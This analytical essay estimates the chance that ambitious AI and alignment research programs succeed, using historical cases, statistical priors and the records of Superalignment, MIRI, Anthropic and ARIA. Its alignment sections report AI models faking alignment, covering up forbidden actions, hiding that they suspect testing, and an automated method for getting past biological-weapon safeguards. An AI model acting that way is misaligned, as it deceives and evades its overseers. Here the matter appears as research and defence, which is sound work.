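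The main score runs from 0 to 100:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimeter) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 96% and 100% would score 89. The organizers informally regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

In CASP, a contest to predict the structures of proteins, the best teams had typically scored around 40 or less out of 100 on the hardest proteins for a decade. The AI company DeepMind entered its neural network AlphaFold in 2018 and came first, scoring nearly 60 on those proteins. DeepMind redesigned the system for 2020, and the new version scored 87 on the hardest proteins, with a median of 92 overall. The organizers declared the problem largely solved for single proteins. Two of the developers shared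 the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold was another success for which DeepMind had not promised a date. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining and had put in a public database. Most of the five programs had no comparable resource to rely on.

### Deep learning and scaling

The successes so far had narrow goals, but some supporters of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, wanted machines with general intelligence from the start. Most experts doubted them for decades. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that simulating networks of nerve cells was important but would probably bring nothing spectacular for ten or twenty years. After Minsky and Papert's critique, funding "soon dwindled to almost nothing", according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

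The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Some researchers then bet that much larger networks, trained on more data, would acquire general abilities. This bet on scaling had unusually good evidence behind it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls steadily as the computing used to train it grows, roughly in proportion to

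(computing)^−0.05.

Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11%, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. The formula gave funders a reason to expect that the next, more expensive model would be better, though it didn't show which abilities would appear as the error fell.

As of 2026, models built this way can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they have delivered much of what the early enthusiasts wanted. They have not yet reached the goal OpenAI adopted in 2018 of outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

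Levermore (2023) checked predictions that AI experts made in 2016 and judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, though more slowly in robotics and game playing. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast that looks reasonable so far.

Whether deep learning counts as a success depends on the start date. Someone who funded neural networks in 1960 to get general intelligence would have waited more than half a century, and most of the researchers they funded would have had little to show for it, while someone who funded a scaling laboratory in 2016 would have seen dramatic results within a few years. Deep learning was also many programs with separate plans and budgets, so counting it as one success leaves out the many groups that tried versions of it and made no progress.

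### What separates these programs from the five

| Program | Target | Date set in advance | Result | Broader hope | Did it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research | 1,000 words, under 10% of sentences misunderstood | 1976 | Met in 1976 | 10,000 words from any speaker | In the 1990s |
| Deep Blue | Beat the world chess champion | None by IBM; 1967 by Simon | Met in 1997 | An understanding of intelligence | No |
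| Desert driving contests | 142 miles, later 132, in ten hours | 2004 | Met in 2005 | A third of ground combat vehicles without crews by 2015 | No |
| City driving contest | 60 miles in traffic in six hours | 2007 | Met in 2007 | Driverless cars on public roads | From 2020, in some cities |
| AlphaFold | Protein shapes about as accurate as laboratory results | None | Largely met in 2020 | Faster biology and drug discovery | Partly |
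| Deep learning and scaling | General intelligence | None agreed | Much of it achieved by 2026 | – | – |

Except for deep learning, all these programs had a target that an outsider could check with a match, a race or a set of test cases. This doesn't fully separate them from the five on the list, because some of those also met their measurable targets without achieving the broader hope behind them. The five have a worse reputation partly because people judge them by that hope. Deep Blue and the desert contests would also look like disappointments if judged that way.

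AlphaFold shows that a measurable target can still be a hard one. CASP and the driving contests also let teams try any method, so the organizers didn't have to guess which would work. Most of the five lacked this advantage, though Speech Understanding Research did have some variety in its methods. Dragon, one of its experimental systems, relied on statistics instead of rules about language, and its designer later co-founded the company that sold one of the first practical dictation programs. The National Research Council concludes that funders should support competing approaches, including unfashionable ones.

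Deep learning remains the exception, because its goal was as broad as Cyc's. Both had measurable progress along the way. Cyc's staff counted assertions, and language model researchers measured prediction error. Unlike the number of assertions, prediction error turned out to be closely related to the abilities people wanted, but nobody could be sure of either result in advance.

### Whether people remember the hype accurately

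Selection can also distort the promises people judge a program against. Muehlhauser's 2016 study of past AI forecasts is useful here because he read several histories of the field and traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources.

He found that some early optimism was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978. Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. But some of the claims in the 1970 *Life* article that quoted Minsky were invented. The article described the Stanford robot Shakey as able to explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

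But the optimists were not typical. Most early AI publications contain no prediction of when machines would match people, and Muehlhauser suggests that skeptics may have had less reason to write about it. McCarthy and Minsky argued with Pierce in public in 1961 but didn't change his mind. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Researchers also remembered their earlier mistakes, and in 1984, while funding was still plentiful, they coined the term "AI winter" to warn each other about what might follow.

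Popular memory is therefore right about a few prominent people but not about the field as a whole. Memory of programs is probably skewed in the same way, because a bold promise followed by a failure makes a better story than a cautious one. For the five programs, however, checking the original documents changes less than one might expect. Dartmouth's proposers never made the promise attributed to them, and ICOT never promised some of what the public expected, but Dostert's forecast and Lenat's deadlines are in print.

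### The failures nobody wrote up

A list of famous failures leaves out lesser-known failures as well as successes. A failed program becomes a cautionary tale only if it was large, expensive or loudly advertised. Few people write histories of the other failures, although Shannon's 1963 description of AI as "scientific wildcatting with many dry holes, a few gushers" suggests that failures were common.

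Some of the forgotten programs were large. When the Fifth Generation project ended, Japan's trade ministry began another ten-year program, Real World Computing, to make computers handle incomplete and ambiguous information as flexibly as people do. The program, which included work on neural networks, produced useful research but nothing close to that ability, and hardly anyone outside the field remembers it. Many companies that sold expert systems in the 1980s also disappeared without leaving a record of what they had promised.

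The list also leaves out successes. The National Research Council noted in 1999 that AI's main commercial successes were mostly hidden inside larger software. DENDRAL, one of the better-known early successes, was a symbolic program begun at Stanford in 1965 to work out the structure of chemical compounds. After about ten years of development, it rivaled expert chemists for certain classes of compound. But lists of successes have their own bias when people compile them too early. One of the Council's examples was the research behind Microsoft's Office assistant, an animated paper clip that offered help. Users disliked it so much that Microsoft later removed it.

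### Which way the list is skewed

The list of five makes AI programs in general look less successful than they were because it leaves out nearly every program with a narrow target, many of which succeeded.

None of the five programs on the list achieved its ambitious goal by its own method, so the list's success rate for broad goals like those of a moonshot is zero, and any error in it must be an underestimate. But the bias is probably small. Deep learning is the only clear success with a comparably broad goal, and it took decades and many separate groups. AlphaFold is a partial second case, since its problem was hard and famous but well defined. The list also omits an unknown number of failures, and counting them alongside these successes would pull the rate back toward zero.

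The list may overstate how often the goals of grand AI programs were attainable. Other people eventually achieved most of what all five programs aimed to do, which makes their failures interesting to look back on. Programs whose goals are still out of reach lack that interest, and people may be more likely to have forgotten them.

We can be fairly confident that the list is biased against narrow programs, because the successes it omits are easy to name. How much it misrepresents broad programs is mostly guesswork. Nobody has compiled a list of ambitious AI programs based on what their founders initially promised, without knowing how the programs ended. The successes described here can't replace such a list, because they too were chosen for their results.

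## What probability of success the record implies

None of the five programs reached its ambitious goal on time, but a funder shouldn't use 0% as a prior for success, because a short run of failures is common even when success is possible. If each program had a 10% chance, the probability that all five would fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the record would be unsurprising at that success rate.

### Zero successes in five

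The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to avoid estimates of zero in the eighteenth century, when he worked out the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After s successes in n attempts, his rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary attempts to the record, one success and one failure. For five programs with no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/7 chance of success, or about 14%. The rule assumes that, before any results came in, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

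Statisticians also use a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains that it puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, to reflect the idea that many events are almost certain either to happen or not to happen. The estimate is then 0.5/6, or about 8%. Both calculations use the same evidence, so the gap between 8% and 14% comes entirely from the starting assumption.

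One can also ask how high the success rate could be before five straight failures became too surprising. Medical researchers do this when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) give the upper limit as

1 − α^(1/n),

where n is the number of cases and α is the probability below which a result counts as too surprising. With n = 5 and the usual α of 5%, the limit is 45%. At that rate, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.55⁵, or 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller still. The 45% is a ceiling and not an estimate. It means that five failures can't rule out a true success rate as high as two in five.

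How each program is scored matters more than the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys. If the Fifth Generation's speed target counts instead of its public vision, there is one success in five, and Laplace's rule gives 2/7, or 29%. If Dartmouth's literal aim counts as well, the estimate rises to 3/7, or 43%. Someone could instead drop Dartmouth because its proposers set no date for their ambitious goals. That leaves no successes in four and an estimate of 1/6, or 17%.

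### Five cases that count as about two

These calculations treat the programs as independent, but most of them relied on symbolic AI, and some shared people, funders or a common fear of Japan. Researchers who study pupils in the same classroom or patients in the same clinic have a similar problem. As Wang and Harhay (2021) explain in *A comparative study of R functions for clustered data analysis*, such observations partly repeat each other, so the "effective" sample size is smaller than the number of people. A common formula is

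effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c),

where c measures how closely the cases resemble each other, from 0 (no more than unrelated cases would) to 1 (they always turn out the same way). If c is 0.375, the five programs count as 5 / 2.5, or two.

Nobody can measure c from five programs, and 0.375 is the value that makes them count as two. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.10 for students taught at the same site. At 0.10, the five programs would count as 3.6. A higher value seems reasonable for programs that mostly bet on the same method, but counting them as about two is a judgment.

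With no successes in two cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/4, the Jeffreys prior gives 1/6, and the upper limit rises to 78%. Laplace's estimate rises from 14% with five failures to 25% with two because the rule starts at 50% before any evidence, and two failures lower it less than five do. The higher estimate comes from weaker evidence, so it is no reason for optimism about moonshots.

### Counting years instead of programs

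Dartmouth lasted eight weeks and Cyc has lasted four decades, yet each counts as one attempt. The alternative is to count the years each program ran. Dartmouth rounds up to 1 year, machine translation adds 12, the Fifth Generation 11, Strategic Computing 10, and Cyc 39 up to Lenat's death in 2023, for a total of 73 program-years. No program reached its ambitious goal by its own method in that time, even late.

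One imaginary success in 73 years is a rate of roughly 1.4% a year. If the chance is the same every year, a ten-year program succeeds with probability 1 − (72/73)¹⁰, or 13%. This is slightly too high, because each further year of failure should lower the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, allow for this. After T years without a success, they put the chance of at least one in the next t years at

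1 − 1 / (1 + t/T).

With T = 73 and t = 10, the result is 12%.

Sevilla and Erdil devised the formula because Laplace's rule can give different answers depending on the unit of time. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single attempt and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other treats it as ten one-year attempts and gets 10/21, or 48%. For the AI programs the unit hardly matters, because the 73-year record is much longer than the ten years being forecast, and Laplace's rule gives about 12% whether one counts in years or months.

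How Cyc is counted matters more, because Cyc supplies over half of the program-years. Lenat's plan allowed ten years for its first stage, and Cycorp later spent much of its effort on customers' projects. If only Cyc's first decade counts, 44 program-years remain. The yearly success rate is then 2.3%, and the chance of success within ten years is 21% at a constant rate or 19% by Sevilla and Erdil's formula.

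All these figures assume that success is as likely in a program's first year as in its tenth, which is unrealistic for research. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their formula, like Laplace's rule, is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect success to take a long time.

### Correcting for the choice of cases

The list of five overrepresents famous disappointments. Suppose people are three times as likely to list a failed program as a successful one. Laplace's estimate of 1/7 corresponds to one success for every six failures. Dividing the failures by three to correct for the bias leaves one success for every two failures, or a probability of 1/3.

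This shortcut probably corrects too much. The list contains no actual successes, so the only one the shortcut can give more weight is the imaginary one from Laplace's rule, and nobody selected that. It is better to apply Laplace's starting assumption to all ambitious programs, and then allow for how people chose the five. If the true success rate is p, the share of failures on the list is

3(1 − p) / (3 − 2p).

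For example, if half of all programs succeed, three quarters of those on the list will be failures, and the chance that all five are failures is 0.75⁵, or 24%. Repeating this for every possible success rate, then averaging the rates with each weighted by the chance it gives of five failures, produces an estimated success rate of about 23%.

The factor of three is only an illustration. The bias is probably smaller for goals as broad as a moonshot's, so the correction should be smaller too.

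### How the measure of success changes the answer

The estimates so far range from 8% to 43%, but the definition of success can move them much further.

| What counts as success | Successes | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goal, on time | 0 of 5 | 14% | 8% |
| Ambitious goal, by the program's own method, at any time | 0 of 5 | 14% | 8% |
| Ambitious goal, by anyone, within ten years of the stated date | 0 of 5 | 14% | 8% |
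| Modest aim on time, for the two programs that had one | 2 of 5 | 43% | 42% |
| Ambitious goal, by anyone, at any time | 5 of 5 | 86% | 92% |

The actual share of successes rises from 0% in the first row to 100% in the last. The 100% is a little too high, since others have achieved most, but not all, of Dartmouth's goals, and the pilot's assistant is still a doubtful success.

The success rate stays at zero when only one condition is relaxed. The programs' own methods produced no successes even with unlimited time, and other methods produced none within ten extra years. The rate rises to the 86% in the last row only when any method counts and there is no deadline, so that figure is not the chance that a particular program will work.

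### Starting from a lower number

The main weakness of Laplace's rule is that it starts at 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* illustrates this with the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, which the rule would have given a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. Engineers knew the chance was much lower, and research funders likewise know that very ambitious projects seldom succeed quickly.

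Davidson met this problem when he tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. If each year since Dartmouth counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson replaced the 50% with a starting probability based on other evidence, then lowered it to account for the years of failure. He called the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some outside information but no details of how the research is going.

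In the simplest version, if the starting probability is 1/N, the estimate after n failures is

1 / (N + n).

With N = 2 this is the same as Laplace's rule after a run of failures. Applying the formula to the five programs shows how much the answer depends on the starting point:

| Starting probability | After two independent failures | After five independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
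| 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

The record is good evidence against high estimates of a moonshot's chance of success, but it can't distinguish between low ones. A funder who thought beforehand that moonshots had even odds should become much more pessimistic. One who started at 10% should barely change that estimate, whether the programs count as five cases or two.

The starting probability therefore has to come from elsewhere. Davidson looked at four reference classes to estimate the chance of building AGI in the first year of trying:

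| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 is a conservative estimate and 1 in 50 an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
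| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed eleven major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. The list has a selection bias because it includes only successes, and his conservative estimate is meant to adjust for that. The second class serves as a check, because if every technology that researchers hoped to build in 2020 had a high yearly chance of success, we should expect an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade. For the third class, he assumed that only two developments in history have been comparable to AGI. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

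Davidson put the starting yearly chance of AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. After 64 years without AGI, that central estimate falls only to 1 in 364, which implies a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. He also tried defining an attempt as a given increase in research effort or computing power instead of a year. Both were growing quickly, so the same period contained more attempts and the probabilities were higher. Combining these versions, he got about 8% by 2036, with other reasonable choices giving from 1% to 18%.

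A yearly chance of 1 in 300 at the outset gives a ten-year effort about a 3% chance of success. Over Davidson's preferred range, that chance varies from 1% to 9%. These estimates are for a whole field trying to build AGI, so a single program with an equally hard goal should have a lower chance. An alignment program might have a higher chance if its goal is easier, but these reference classes provide no evidence that it is.

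Davidson deliberately left out any judgment of how close researchers were to AGI, and meant the resulting 8% as a starting point. It now looks far too low, given how many kinds of intellectual work AI systems can do in 2026. A prior for alignment research could also come to look too low if a program began to show clear results.

There is little evidence about how well such rules predict research. The blog *Measure is unceasing* (2023) set up a test to see whether, after a few years, people had resolved about as many of 206 mathematical conjectures as Laplace's rule implied. The rule assumes that each conjecture's chance of being resolved stays constant from year to year, which is harder to believe now that AI systems prove new theorems.

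### Funding many long shots

A program with a low probability of success can still be a good investment. Open Philanthropy describes an approach it calls hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. It is willing to support work that is more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit is high enough. It would regard a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. At an Open Philanthropy (2017) event, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization, imagined a funder making ten big bets. Nine fail "miserably and even comically", but the tenth does so well that the whole set is a good investment.

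One of Open Philanthropy's examples is the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded both the Dartmouth summer and the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution. Many people credit the improved crops from that research with saving over a billion lives. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the example may reflect survivorship bias, because nobody knows how many projects failed for each success of this kind.

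For a program to break even on average, its benefit if it succeeds must be about 7 times its cost at a 14% probability of success, 12 times at 8% and 25 times at 4%. If solving a central alignment problem would be worth thousands of times what the research costs, funding it would be justified at any of these probabilities. The probability matters more when a funder has to choose between a moonshot and incremental work that is also valuable.

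If a funder backs ten alignment agendas, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At 4% each, it falls to about 34%.

Shared assumptions reduce these figures. Suppose all ten agendas depend on the same idea about how neural networks work. The idea has a 50% chance of being right, and if it is, each agenda has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 45%. If the agendas are so similar that they all succeed or all fail together, that probability is only 10%, and backing ten gives the funder no better chance of a success than backing one.

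Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about using several safety techniques at once. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion, but if their failures always coincide, the risk is still 10%. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to five of the same conditions, including a model that only pretends to be aligned. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalizes from its alignment training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it covers techniques rather than research programs. Still, it suggests that agendas with different names can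 easily fail for the same reason.

The average number of successes is one in all of these examples. Shared assumptions only bunch the successes together, so the funder gets several or none. This bunching matters a great deal in alignment, where a second solution to the same problem is worth much less than the first, but it wouldn't matter for grants whose benefits add up, such as grants that each save a separate group of people.

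A funder may therefore do better by adding an agenda that looks weaker but depends on different assumptions. Suppose the funder replaces one of the ten agendas that rely on the same idea with an unrelated one that has only a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successes falls, but the probability of at least one rises from 44.6% to 46.1%.

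## Alignment programs that set themselves goals and dates

Alignment research now has a short record, which is a closer reference class than machine translation or Cyc. Four organizations have published an ambitious goal for an alignment program, and three of them set a date. OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have ended their programs. Anthropic and the British research agency ARIA have changed their plans, but their target dates have not passed.

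### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set the most ambitious goal. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave a new team four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AXRP podcast.

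The usual way to align a language model relies on people to rate its answers, which stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, run it on vast computing power, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. OpenAI would first have to align this automated researcher. To do so, it planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search automatically for dangerous behavior and suspicious internal activity, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

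The announcement defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved. This test is stricter than a numerical target the team could have set for itself, but it doesn't specify how many experts have to agree.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. As the company bought more, that amount would have become a much smaller share of its total. OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute to the goal, so outsiders could not easily check whether it kept the promise.

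The team's best-known result came in December 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small model in place of a human supervisor and a much larger one in place of a superintelligence. The small model labeled examples, making many mistakes, and the large one learned from the labels. The researchers then measured

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

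where the student is the large model trained on the faulty labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 84%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap. GPT-4 came close to that figure on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies actually align models.

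Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other research groups, which it described as integrating the work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

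Superalignment's end is weak evidence about whether its research plan could have worked, because the team had less than a quarter of its planned time and apparently much less than its promised resources. It is better evidence that a company's commitment to a moonshot can lapse quickly. A prior estimate of a moonshot's chance of success should include that risk, though a funder who controls the money can reduce it.

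### MIRI's new research directions

MIRI started new lines of research in 2017 to clear up the most basic confusions about intelligence and alignment before AI could cause a catastrophe. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) called this goal difficult but possible. The only deadline was the arrival of dangerous AI, much as it is for ARC. MIRI called the work "deconfusion", which means finding concepts clear enough that people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity, which still confused the best mathematicians in 1700.

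The new projects involved much more programming than MIRI's earlier, mostly mathematical research, and the institute hired experienced software engineers for them. It had plenty of money at first, having passed the last of its fundraising targets in 2017. A year later it raised $946,981 from 345 donors, short of its second target of $1.2 million. Hiring was harder than raising money. MIRI had planned to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, but by its 2018 fundraiser the research staff had grown by two.

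According to MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), the institute had decided to keep new results private by default because it worried that some could help people build more powerful AI. It did publish forecasts of how much progress it expected each year. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant divided the institute's alignment work into five areas and made a prediction for each. Such forecasts can warn an organization early that its research is going slowly, but only insiders could compare them with unpublished results.

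In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Progress had been slower than they wanted. In early 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy its priorities because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time.

Few organizations admit failure as plainly as MIRI did, and it did so after less than four years. But because the research was secret, outsiders can't check whether the ideas were wrong, too hard for a small staff, or dropped too soon, or whether the work had useful by-products. MIRI's public research from the same years had more influence, particularly a 2019 paper, written with outside researchers, on the risk that a trained model pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

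### Anthropic's aim for 2027

Anthropic's goal concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In April 2025 its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop AI's progress but people can influence the order in which things are built. He wanted interpretability to arrive before very powerful models. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported that he set the company the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The goal had no published budget.

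The goal also came without a test for whether it had been met. Showing that a method detects most of a model's problems requires knowing how many there are, and nobody knows that for a real model. Researchers can get around this by planting problems in a model and counting how many the method finds, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. The date is also unclear, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than four weeks away, or before it ends.

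For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain fully how a network works. Researchers tried to break a model's internal activity into components that each had a recognizable meaning, then trace how the components combined to produce an answer. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026) announced that the team had largely shifted to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult. Meanwhile, models had become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Anthropic's models and others had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

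The new methods include one that translates a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from an activation, the list of numbers a model produces at one stage of its processing. One copy of the model describes the list in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The two copies train together to reduce

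error = distance between h and R(V(h)),

where h is the activation, V is the copy that writes the description, and R is the copy that turns it back into numbers. A description that omits something important makes the reconstruction worse. However, training doesn't require the text to be true, so the researchers compared what it told them with the results of other methods.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In another test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those using the method did better than those using other tools. Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on its products on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

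That suggests the company has not yet met its goal. The change of plan may still help it do so, since detecting most problems never required explaining everything a network does. Anthropic still says the team's purpose is to explain models' behavior and use those explanations to find hidden problems. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. He used to see interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he disputes this in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which he wrote partly in response to Amodei.

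### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds high-risk research for the British government. Its Safeguarded AI program has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024, and ends at the close of 2027. The first director, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that testing an AI system can reveal a problem but can't show that there are none. He wanted a mathematical guarantee of the form

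for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p,

where I is the set of all the conditions the system might plausibly start from, and p is the highest acceptable risk.

Suppose an AI system will balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers, helped by other AI systems, first write a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as unsafe, such as a blackout. An AI then searches for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below p under all the conditions in I, including every pattern of demand the engineers consider plausible. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the controller is used only if the proof is valid. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people have to trust the model of the grid but not the AI that found the proof. If the model leaves out something important, the proof is worth little.

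The plan depends on explicit descriptions of the world, so it looks like a return to symbolic AI. Dalrymple anticipated this comparison and quoted Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. The program would supply a general language for the descriptions, and AI systems would do much of the writing under expert supervision, instead of people writing them all by hand as Cyc's staff did.

ARIA originally aimed to end the program with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing or planning clinical trials. The AI had to perform better and more robustly than existing methods, in a use that could be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's much larger hope was that countries might agree to use powerful AI only in the form of guaranteed systems, if researchers around the world reached a consensus that such systems were feasible within 15 years and would meanwhile deliver more than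 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

The largest piece of the plan was an £18 million award, about 30% of the budget, for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning it needed. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 toward technical milestones that applicants were to propose.

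ARIA canceled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the abilities the award was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the program's software tools.

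ARIA then changed the program a second time, dropping its planned round of funding for uses such as power grids and making cybersecurity the main field of application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

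Ammann adds in the revised plan (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) that timely international agreement on guaranteed systems had become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. Success in the narrow sense now means a working set of tools and credible demonstrations that AI can help prove important systems safe. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control.

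This is a more modest goal. A DARPA program had already shown that software with a mathematical proof of correctness could withstand determined attacks, including aboard a crewed helicopter. The remaining task is to show that AI makes such proofs cheap enough to use widely. The original demonstration is still possible, since ARIA let the projects it had already funded continue. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building mathematical models of those supply chains. But ARIA no longer plans the funding round that was meant to put such work into use.

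### Scores so far

| Program | Goal | Date | On time? | Late, by its own method? | By other means? | By-products so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | Mid-2027, not yet passed | No; disbanded in 2024 | Open | Open | Research on weak supervisors |
| MIRI's new directions | Clear up basic confusions about alignment | None, except before dangerous AI | No date to meet | Unlikely; MIRI gave up | Open | Mostly unpublished |
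| Anthropic's interpretability aim | Reliably detect most model problems | "By 2027", not yet passed | Open | Too early | Too early | Monitors, tools for auditing models |
| Safeguarded AI, original goal | A guaranteed AI system that outperforms existing operations | End of 2027, not yet passed | Open, but unlikely | Too early | Too early | Models of supply chains |
| Safeguarded AI, revised goal | Credible demonstrations, first in cybersecurity | End of 2027, not yet passed | Open | Too early | Too early | Open-source tools, still in development |

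So far, no program has succeeded except in its by-products, and only Superalignment has definitely missed its date. Its team has closed, so it can't align superintelligence by mid-2027, though somebody else could in principle. If another laboratory does so after that date using automated alignment researchers, which was Superalignment's method, the program will count as a late success.

A narrower safety goal has gone better. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one set in February 2026 and due by 1 January 2027. The company wanted to develop an internal method that could get past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. It was moderately confident of success and had a technical approach in mind. It declared the goal met on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated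 system with the outsiders' results on its biological safeguards. Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal concerned misuse rather than alignment, but the goal did have a definite measure, as most of AI's earlier successes did.

### The case for changing course

Each of the four organizations dropped or rewrote its plan within four years, but that does not necessarily mean they managed their research badly. ARIA's cancellation is the easiest to defend, because the award would have bought very little if commercial laboratories were about to produce the same abilities. Dalrymple praised the agency for letting directors change direction before they had a complete new plan. DARPA, by contrast, kept its land vehicle on its demonstration schedule long after the research had fallen behind.

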